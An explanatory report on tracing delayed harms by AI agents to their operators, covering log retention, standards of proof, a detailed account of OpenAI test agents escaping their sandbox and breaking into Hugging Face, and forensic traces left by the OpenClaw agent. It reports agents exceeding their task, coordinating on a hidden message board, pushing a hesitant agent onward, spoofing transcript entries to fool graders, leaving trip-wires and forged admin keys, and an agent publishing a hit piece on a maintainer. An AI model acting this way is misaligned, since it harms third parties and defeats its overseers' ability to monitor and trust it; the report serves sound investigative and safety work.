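# Tracing delayed harms by AI agents to the people who directed them

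## What delay does to the evidence

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running code, sending messages and filling in web forms, with little supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes two differences between agents and earlier systems. Agents act directly on the outside world, for example on a flight-booking site, whereas chatbots deal only with their users. Agents can also adapt to instructions that leave out a lot, whereas conventional programs do what their code specifies.

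The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task. Operators of capable agents usually pay a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, to run the language model, and the agent sends the provider a request whenever it needs the model to work out the next step. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party can see. The provider can log the input, output, time, session and account of every request, but it cannot see what the agent does elsewhere. The victim sees the harm and perhaps some network traffic, neither of which identifies the provider's customer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the two companies investigated separately and had to combine their findings before anyone could connect the attack to its source. If an operator runs the model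 on private hardware, there is no provider log.

A harm is delayed when it occurs well after the operator's last instruction. Delay makes attribution, or establishing who is behind an act, harder because the operator may have closed the account and the provider may have deleted the log by the time the harm occurs. Investigators then have to find what other evidence could tie the harm to the operator and judge whether it is enough for attribution.

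People worried about this before today's agents existed. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed "attacks further removed in time and space" among plausible future threats. The phrase refers to physical attacks that an autonomous machine carries out far from whoever started them, sometimes where nobody can send it a command. They illustrate the physical threats with a fictional police report. A cleaning robot enters a ministry's underground car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots into a lift, and spends the day of the attack sweeping corridors. When it visually detects the finance minister, it drives up to her and a hidden bomb goes off. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply store in Potsdam, but the buyer paid cash and they have no further leads.

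In that story, the investigators fail more because the buyer paid in cash than because of the delay. Still, they might have identified the buyer from shop camera footage if they had asked for it before the shop recorded over it. Brundage and colleagues also expected a change in who attacks, because someone confident that nobody will trace an attack may be more willing to launch one.

### What happened, what caused it, who must answer

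An investigation of a delayed harm has to establish what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) call these tasks reconstruction, causal attribution and accountability in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do. They argue that current practice conflates the three, although each needs a different kind of proof and courts and regulators seek only accountability.

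*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, by Herbert Lin, gives an office example in which tracing an action to a computer does not establish who is responsible. Bill opens his computer and finds a spreadsheet missing. Network records show that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it the evening before. Susan may have deleted it by mistake, someone may have tricked her into deleting it, or an intruder may have used her login. If she was tricked, her action caused the loss, but she bears no meaningful responsibility for it.

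*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. An operator's instruction, the model's behaviour and a web page that the agent read might jointly suffice for some harm. If the rest of the set would not suffice without the instruction, the instruction was a cause, even if it was not the only one or the main one. On this account an agent can be a cause too, but it cannot be liable, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. People or institutions have to answer for the harm, and there may be a great many of them. The paper also treats causation as a precondition of legal liability, so an investigator who cannot show that the instruction contributed to the harm cannot establish that the operator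 is liable for giving it.

### From machine to sponsor

Lin distinguishes three answers to "who did it": the machine, the person who started the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible. When an agent depends on a model provider, there is also an account between the machine and the person, so tracing goes from the machine to the account, then to the person, and then to any sponsor.

In Lin's scenario, a man in Greece called George attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. Investigators first find the Arkansas IP address and ask the internet service provider which customer was using it. The provider may be unable to tell them, because it keeps records of who had which address only briefly or because many customers share one address. If investigators do reach Karen's computer, malware on it may lead them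 to Greece. They may find a login there in George's name, but a thief could have used it. George is also a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose boss dines with a Russian intelligence officer. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing among them takes legal and political judgement as well as facts.

Proving one step does not prove the next, though it may supply clues. Investigators may also become confident of a later step before an earlier one. In 2013 the security company Mandiant tied a long spying campaign to a particular unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, but was unsure of the real names of the individuals it had profiled.

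### Four kinds of delay

The simplest delay is a clock trigger, which sets off the harmful act on a chosen date. Lin mentions tampered hardware that destroys a computer on a set day. An agent could similarly schedule an ordinary script. Because the script never calls the model, the provider's log for the day of the harm may contain nothing.

With a condition trigger, an agent acts only when a particular event occurs, as when the fictional robot waited for the minister. Even the operator may not know when the harm will come, so investigators learn little from finding out who was online that day. In a real case, the Stuxnet software disrupted Iran's nuclear programme without live control. Brundage and colleagues note that such a program cannot receive commands once it is inside computers with no outside connection.

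Other delays occur because the agent is working throughout on a task that takes months. *Agency and Agents*, a 2026 commentary from One Useful Thing, describes AI companies as trying to build long-running agents that need no human intervention, so this kind of delay should become common. It probably leaves the most records, but it also gives the agent the most opportunity to depart from what its operator asked for. Chocron and colleagues observe that an agent working over a long horizon may adopt intermediate goals that its operator never specified.

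The last kind arises when one agent leaves material, such as a file, a web page or an entry in a shared memory, and another agent later reads and acts on it. Sardianos and colleagues list "memory poisoning", the planting of hostile content in an agent's stored memory, among the attacks an investigator must expect. Attribution is hardest in this case because the agent that does the damage may belong to someone who has never heard of the person who wrote the material. Its provider's log then leads investigators to that innocent operator.

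### Day 0, day 150, day 215

Suppose an operator gives an agent an instruction on day 0, the agent commits the harmful act on day 150, and investigators ask the provider for records on day 215. The provider deletes each record 180 days after making it. It therefore deleted the record of the instruction on day 180, five weeks before the investigators asked, but will keep the record of the act until day 330.

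Let *R* be the retention period (how long the provider keeps a record), *d* the days from instruction to act, and *q* the days from act to request. The act's record survives if *q* ≤ *R*, but the instruction's record survives only if *d* + *q* ≤ *R*. Here *R* is 180, *q* is 65 and *d* + *q* is 215, so only the act's record survives. Investigators had *R* − *d*, or 30 days, after the act to request the instruction's record. If the delay had been longer than 180 days, even an immediate request after the harm could not have recovered the instruction.

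An operator who knows *R* can choose a *d* that exceeds it, and Sardianos and colleagues list waiting out the retention period among an adversary's options. The obvious remedy is a larger *R*. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) noted that delayed and diffuse effects may require longer retention, and some laws set a minimum retention period. But logs can contain personal information, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, so keeping them longer increases the privacy risk to the many users who harmed nobody.

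The arithmetic is slightly too pessimistic in one respect. A language model generally works only from what a request contains, so agents commonly resend their instructions with each request, and the input logged on day 150 may include the original wording from day 0. This depends on the kind of delay. A scheduled script sends no request to a model, so there is no input to log. An agent on a long task may have replaced its original instruction with a summary. If the agent acted on material left by another agent, the log may contain the text without identifying its author. Even a copy of the original wording logged on day 150 shows only what the agent's input contained that day, which is weaker evidence than a record of someone typing it on day 0.

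Delay also means that the operator need not be at a computer when the harm occurs. Lin lists typing rhythm and webcam pictures as ways to tie a particular person to a keyboard. No such evidence can exist for day 150, because nobody was typing. The operator may have been asleep or on another continent, which would neither implicate nor clear them.

Other causes may also have intervened during the 150 days. Someone may have changed the agent's memory. The provider may have replaced the model with a version that interprets the same instruction differently. A third party may have planted an instruction on a web page that the agent visited. Any operator, guilty or innocent, can blame one of these, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the claim is true.

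One way to tell them apart is to rerun the episode without a suspected cause and see whether the harm still occurs. To make this possible, Sardianos and colleagues propose that the system record the model version, the random settings and every response from the agent's tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly recommends storing the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with timestamps and identifiers. If the provider has retired the model and nobody can run it, investigators have to test a different system from the one that did the harm.

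Chocron and colleagues judge existing methods (platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails, legal process) sufficient for tracing individual incidents, and think the main shortage is of time and people to work through many of them. That seems right for recent incidents. Tracing older ones depends on which records outlast the provider's log, as payment records often do.

### How sure is sure enough

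A standard of proof determines how convincing evidence must be before a court may act on it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three main standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital indefinitely, and explained them in terms of who bears the risk of a mistake.

In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. American courts call this standard a preponderance of the evidence, and English courts call it the balance of probabilities. Under it, the two sides share the risk of error about equally. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which puts almost all of that risk on society. Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard that courts use where more than money is at stake, as in some fraud claims and in deportation. The U.S. Supreme Court chose it for Addington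 over the ordinary civil standard because he stood to lose his liberty. It did not require the criminal standard because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the standard might be impossible to meet. The Court attached no percentages to the standards and conceded that nobody really knows how far their wording changes what jurors decide.

Governments that blame a foreign state usually use the terms of intelligence agencies instead, which rate likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true. Confidence concerns how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and analysts rate it high, moderate or low. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), forbids analysts from combining a confidence level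 and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers mix them up. The likelihood terms correspond roughly as follows.

| ODNI term | Range | UK government term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
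| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Confidence is less clearly defined than likelihood. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) complained that the American directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies apply different criteria. They also doubted that the two scales can be cleanly separated, and thought it was nonsense to write "almost certainly" and then "we have low confidence in this judgment". Private analysts write their own definitions. *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the non-profit CIS, defines high confidence as having good information from several mostly trustworthy sources with little conflict between them. *Confidence Assessment*, from the security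 company Sophos, adds a low potential for deception and warns that a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. High confidence is therefore not the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Losing records tends to weaken investigators' confidence in their estimate of who was responsible before it changes the estimate itself. On day 215 the investigators can tie the act to an account and, through payments, the account to a person. That person probably gave the instruction. The missing log does not make anyone else a better suspect, but without it one new fact could overturn the estimate. The provider could reasonably suspend the account on this evidence, and a victim suing for damages might persuade a court that the account holder more likely than not set the task. A prosecutor would also have to address the possibility that the agent acted on a poisoned memory or a planted web page, and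 the record that might have ruled those out was deleted on day 180.

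## The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. Some found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet on 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

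All this happened within a week of the start of the runs, so most of the records still existed when investigators looked for them. Even so, the two companies did not establish whose agents were involved until 20 July.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, apparently with software built for security research, but not which model the agents ran on. It thought someone had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Neither explanation included the possibility that a developer was testing its own models.

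Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs. The agents worked from a sandbox they had taken over, which a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Hugging Face copied some of the logs from that sandbox while forcing the agents out. It later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, which it had matched against its own platform logs. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July. Most of the actions failed, according to a Hugging Face passage that skybrian, a forum user, quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators therefore had to find the successful path among thousands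 of failed attempts.

Hugging Face also used AI in its investigation. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because a request full of attack code looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and used it to decode most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

By then Hugging Face knew in great detail what had happened, but it could not identify an operator, for several reasons. Its log contained commands, which look the same whichever model wrote them. The requests to the model were in the records of whoever ran it, and Hugging Face did not know whom to ask. (One way around this is to plant a canary, distinctive text that a provider can search for in its logs.) The network connections led to Modal's customer and to public web services that the agents used as relays.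 The accounts led to bystanders, because the agents logged in with passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. One agent found 14 of these in a single public dataset.

The security company Vectra AI adds that the attack lacked the signs analysts usually rely on, such as an online persona or a group of people who reuse the same methods. But Hugging Face did have at least one trace of OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mentions that Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so requests from its network were probably not unusual.

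### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, just after noon UTC, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the runs that afternoon. OpenAI had no indication at that point of a connection to Hugging Face. The alert came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Without that attack, OpenAI would not have had this alert to follow.

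A file from an earlier run led OpenAI's staff to an account on an outside storage service, which the company calls only Organization 1. Agents had used the account from 9 to 13 July as a staging area for credentials and attack code. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account, and asked Hugging Face to rotate them (replace them so that the old ones stop working). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while dealing with the break-in. It also said that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

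Whoever filled the storage account had two of the same credentials as whoever broke into Hugging Face, but this does not prove they were the same party, because people copy credentials. Anyone could have found the 14 credentials in the public dataset. The agents also stole others from inside Hugging Face's production systems, and a match on two of those would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI did not specify which kind matched, and concluded only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident.

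A shared storage account is a more specific match, but the account belonged to a customer of Organization 1, not to the attackers. The customer's login had leaked into a public archive, where an agent found it. An investigator who relied only on the account's registration details would have accused an innocent person. A second intruder could also have used the leaked login and copied the Hugging Face credentials stored in the account. That would explain both matches, so an investigator shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

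Only the hostname points to OpenAI. Outsiders would have had little reason to know the name of an internal server. But a hostname identifies only a machine, and an outside hacker working through that machine would leave the same trace. Someone who had learned the name could also have planted it to frame OpenAI.

Together, the matches make it very unlikely that there were two unrelated attackers. An outsider would have had to use the same leaked account, hold the same credentials and know the name of OpenAI's server, all in the same few days. This evidence is easily enough to conclude that the companies were investigating one incident, and probably enough to persuade a civil court that the attack came through OpenAI's systems. It would not show whether an agent, an employee or an intruder was behind the attack. OpenAI needed its own transcripts to determine that, because they record each agent's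 commands and written reasoning.

Vectra AI argues that the break-in was linked to OpenAI only because OpenAI came forward. That claim may be too strong, since Hugging Face had the hostname and could have investigated it. OpenAI has not said when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether anyone there recognised it. Without OpenAI's cooperation, though, Hugging Face could have traced the break-in only as far as the company, because it would not have had the transcripts.

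### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour before. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

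On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it crashed. Staff discovered the administrator access on 5 July. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July.

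According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. They seem to have thought they were dealing with a compromised server, and the repair made sense for that problem. It is still odd that they did not know about the board, because the staff who investigated the scan on 27 June had identified it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

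The warnings are relevant to what the operator knew before the attack, and so to whether it could have foreseen the harm, as California alleges in its suit against OpenAI. They do little to identify who carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

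The July repair also removed evidence from the working system. OpenAI kept the old server's storage, but the new server started with an empty message board. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days just before it.

The board's effects also continued after it was emptied. OpenAI had trained its research model while the first board existed, and agents running that model set up another one on 8 July, this time by writing messages into folder names. OpenAI thinks using improvised channels during training probably made the idea more obvious to them. If so, part of the cause was training that took place weeks earlier, and investigators could not have found it from the July logs alone.

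### Agents that gave each other orders

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

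The agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how to fool the grader they expected to face. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they had already worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have just submitted the flags. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent was trying to steal solutions to the test. That was reasonable given the actions it could see, but identifying the real motive required the agents' written reasoning.

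Some agents acted somewhat like leaders. One, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the reviewers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE. But the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were other agents, including JAN183411, which was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

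At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside them shut them down. The eleven agents that the reviewers' AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Other agents carried on and downloaded Hugging Face's source code on 13 July.

Orders from one agent could also push against another's hesitation, and perhaps override it. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its reasoning that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

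Someone looking for the person who ordered the attack would therefore find many orders, all from agents. OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the flaw specified in its task. This instruction survives and helps OpenAI, the operator, whereas in the example of day 0 and day 150 investigators needed the missing instruction as evidence against the operator. It shows that OpenAI did not ask for the break-in, but not that OpenAI took enough care to prevent one.

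Porter and colleagues' test of causation gives much the same result. OpenAI's decision to run the agents was a necessary part of any set of conditions that produced the harm. This is much harder to say of any particular agent, since several reproduced the same techniques in separate runs and could probably have replaced one another.

### The key that earlier agents left behind

On 13 July agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator passes. On 19 July agents in a separate run found signing-key material in a part of Artifactory's storage that they could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with code for forging passes and what was needed to decrypt the key material. The later agents used it to make a new administrator pass, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI reports that these later agents ran on a different model, from the same family as its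 forthcoming Astra but with its own later training.

In this real case, the delay arose because one agent left material that another later acted on. Whoever started the later run had not arranged the theft of the key, and whoever started the earlier run had not chosen what later agents would do with it. Neither set of instructions would explain how the agents became administrators on 19 July, so an investigator would have to trace the key from one run to the next.

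Both runs belonged to OpenAI, so the same organisation is answerable for both. But HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories where agents had left files that outsiders could find. The security company catalogued 547 objects there and retrieved 510, including attack tools and stolen files that were largely intact. Another operator's agent could have found and used those tools.

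HiddenLayer's collection is also useful because the company gathered the files through its own monitoring. The later accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face are not fully independent of each other, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline (Fortune, 2026).

Agents also left condition triggers. Wijk and colleagues describe "trip-wires", small automated programs that an agent set to go off when it submitted its task. These programs sent information about the grader to the message board. They did little harm in themselves, but the agent that set one had stopped running by the time it sent the information.

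### An operator that helped

OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it held the instructions, the transcripts and the server logs, and it searched them voluntarily. It had intended no harm, and it contacted Hugging Face before it knew this would implicate it. An operator who had planned the attack would have had good reason to stay silent on 20 July. If that operator had rented the model from another company, investigators would also have had to work out which company to ask.

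It also helped that OpenAI made the connection only a week after the attack ended. Even by then, containers (the temporary environments in which agents ran their code) had reset and erased some records of what the agents did. Partly for this reason, most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed were missing a small amount of activity.

Some of the surviving entries were false, because the agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. In one, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, and in their written reasoning the agents discussed fooling the automated grader but never people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors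 see. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents gained enough access to alter the original. The reviewers thought agents were unlikely to have changed the original much, but they could not rule this out.

OpenAI also set the limits of the review. It ended the period under investigation at 13 July, so the reviewers did not examine the reuse of the key on 19 July. It could redact anything that was not public, although the reviewers believed they had disclosed every redaction important to their conclusions. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and admitted that they might not have noticed if its output was misleading. OpenAI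 had blocked access to the main model as a precaution, so the reviewers could not run it at all. They therefore could not test whether agents using the same model would still have attacked Hugging Face without the message board.

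## What a personal agent leaves on its owner's computer

OpenAI could search its own servers after the Hugging Face attack, but when a private individual runs an agent, most of the comparable records are on a computer that outsiders may be unable to find. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting software matplotlib, had this problem in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking him. He had rejected the agent's code because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent looked up his past work and personal information, got some facts wrong, and accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

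The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, accounts and messaging apps. People install it on their own machines, so there was no central company for Shambaugh to ask. He had only the agent's public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He charted that activity in a later post on The Shamblog and found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. A person was therefore unlikely to have been typing everything, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time, so a person may still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh also looked at the times of day when the agent was active, but it was often replying to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when they were awake.

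He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. Someone came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. This person could post on the agent's blog. That is good evidence that they controlled it by then, but it does not reveal their name. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still listed the deployer as unknown.

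In the account Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, the operator said the agent had been a social experiment, that they usually sent it messages of five to ten words, and that they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He conceded that the operator might have made up the whole account, since nobody else had any logs beyond GitHub's. The operator's computer probably held much better evidence.

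### Comparing the disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what evidence OpenClaw leaves on its owner's computer. They first read its source code to learn where it might store data. Then they installed it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and copied the entire disk before and after one action, such as sending the agent a message or having it add a calendar event. They used software to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps between the two copies. After filtering out changes that the operating system makes anyway, they opened the remaining files and checked them against that action.

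The researchers knew what they had asked the agent to do, so they could work out what each trace means. An investigator has to infer the request from the traces, which is harder, but can use the researchers' catalogue to decide which files to open.

They sort the evidence into five classes:

- **Reasoning:** the agent's written explanation of what it is doing.
- **Identity and configuration:** which model it uses, what personality its owner gave it, and what it has permission to do.
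- **Knowledge:** its stored memories and its notes about its owner.
- **Communication:** who sent it messages, through which app, and what it replied.
- **Actions:** the commands it ran, the files it changed and the tasks it scheduled.

Most of these traces describe the agent, so an investigator trying to identify the person who directed it relies mainly on communication records and the agent's configuration. When someone instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram, OpenClaw can store the message with the time and the sender's display name, username and numeric ID. The configuration may list the accounts from which the agent accepts instructions. It also holds the credentials for the model provider, which lead to an account with that provider. All of these identify accounts, so someone still has to show who was using the account at the time.

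OpenClaw may leave unusually informative traces. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. The researchers in that study recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of actions. AutoGen's developers had dropped its runtime logging, but the researchers also hadn't been looking for either kind of evidence.

### What stays and what goes

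The conversation transcript is the richest record, with the owner's messages, the agent's replies, any reasoning the provider returned, and each command with its result. When a user deletes a conversation, the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert tested removes it from the index and renames the file, but leaves the contents on the disk. OpenClaw also stores the definition of each scheduled task, a history of when each task ran and how it ended, and backups of earlier configurations. An investigator can compare the backups to estimate which model and permissions the agent had on a given date.

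Other records disappear quickly. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs, which list technical events, once they are more than 24 hours old. An agent can also delegate work to temporary helpers called subagents, and the register of these subagents drops entries after about an hour by default. A subagent's transcript often survives, so an investigator may still be able to connect the subagent to the agent that created it.

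In the tested version, OpenClaw clears old logs when the program starts or when someone changes its logging settings. If nobody has restarted it since the harm, logs older than a day might still exist. Investigators should therefore copy the disk before they open the program.

Gruber and Hilgert tested a single version of OpenClaw, from February 2026, on one operating system. They did not study how long the evidence lasts, which matters a lot for delayed harm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the August release moved conversations from separate files into a database, so some of the file locations in the study are out of date. The release also has an optional incognito mode, which keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript on disk. Even in that mode, the model provider receives every message, and OpenClaw keeps some records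 that leave out the conversation's content.

### From 1 March to 30 May

Suppose an operator sends an agent a Telegram message on 1 March, asking it to delete a former client's shared files on 30 May. The agent schedules a one-off task, which runs on that date and deletes the files. Investigators copy the operator's disk on 2 June.

In the version that Gruber and Hilgert tested, the evidence could be strong. The transcript for 1 March would contain the request, the sender's Telegram ID and the command that created the task. The run history for 30 May would contain the same task's ID. An investigator could use that ID to trace the deletion back to the message, if both records had lasted 90 days.

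Under the default settings that OpenClaw documented later in 2026, much less would remain. The table assumes that the task ran in its own fresh session, one of the options OpenClaw offers, and that the operator did not use the original conversation again.

| Record | What it would show | State on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation of 1 March | The request, the sender and the creation of the task | Probably gone since about 31 March |
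| Task definition | The date and the instruction to carry out | Gone since the task succeeded on 30 May |
| Run history | That a task with this ID ran on 30 May, and how it ended | Probably still there |
| Session of 30 May | The commands and any recorded reasoning | Probably gone since 31 May |
| Runtime logs | Technical events on either date | Probably gone |
| Audit ledger | Which agent ran and which tools it used, without content | Nothing for 1 March; 30 May still there |

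OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* sets a 30-day limit for inactive sessions. Since the delay is 90 days, the record of the request would have expired two months before the harm. The same settings put no age limit on archived copies of conversations that a user has reset or deleted, so an operator who deleted the conversation on 1 March might leave better evidence than one who stopped using it.

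By default, OpenClaw deletes the definition of a one-off task after the task succeeds. It also removes the session entry for a separate run after 24 hours. The run history has no such time limit, but it keeps only the latest 2,000 entries per task, which is more than enough for a task that ran once.

The audit ledger is a newer record that lists which agent ran, when, and which tools it used. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger keeps entries for up to 30 days and leaves out the text of messages and commands. OpenClaw can also record who started each run, but only if the owner turns this feature on.

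On 2 June the investigators could therefore show that the agent ran a scheduled task on 30 May and used a tool at about the time the files vanished. They could not tell from these records what the task was or who had asked for it. The evidence might be enough to suspect the computer's owner, but if the owner claimed that someone else had planted the instruction, that would be hard to disprove.

An upgrade could have preserved evidence of the deleted task. When a user upgrades from the older version to the newer one, OpenClaw copies its schedule into the database and renames the old file without deleting it. If the operator upgraded in April, the renamed file should still contain the task as it was on the day of the upgrade, and the deletion on 30 May would not have affected it.

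The model provider might also have a log of the run on 30 May. If the task ran in a fresh session, the log would contain the text of the task but not the earlier conversation, and the agent may have written that text in its own words instead of copying the operator's message. If the task was an ordinary script, which OpenClaw can also schedule, the provider may have no log of it.

### Who started it

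A scheduled task shows that the act was planned in advance, but not whether a person or the agent planned it. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun said they had told it to create scheduled reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself, so its schedule may have contained many tasks that no human had thought of.

Gruber and Hilgert propose tracing each important action backwards through the transcript and placing it on a spectrum with four labels: the operator directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it by itself, or the evidence is not enough to decide.

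The deletion on 30 May could fall under any of these labels. If the message of 1 March asked the agent to delete the client's files, the operator directly instructed the act. If it asked the agent to tidy the shared folders by the end of May, the agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction, and an investigator would want to know whether the operator could have expected the result. If the agent scheduled the deletion after reading an old note, with no request from anyone, it started the act itself. If the conversation has expired, the act should be labelled indeterminate, even though the operator may have asked for exactly what happened.

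Investigators can use the run history to find actions with no user message just before them, but every delayed task looks like that on the day it runs, even if a user requested it earlier. They have to find out how the task was created before they can conclude that the agent acted alone.

Even if MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, the public evidence alone does not settle whether the agent's attack was an interpreted instruction or an act that the agent started. The operator had instructed the agent to blog frequently and, when it reported comments on its code, usually told it to respond without asking first. Attacking a critic is one way to carry out those instructions, though hardly an obvious one.

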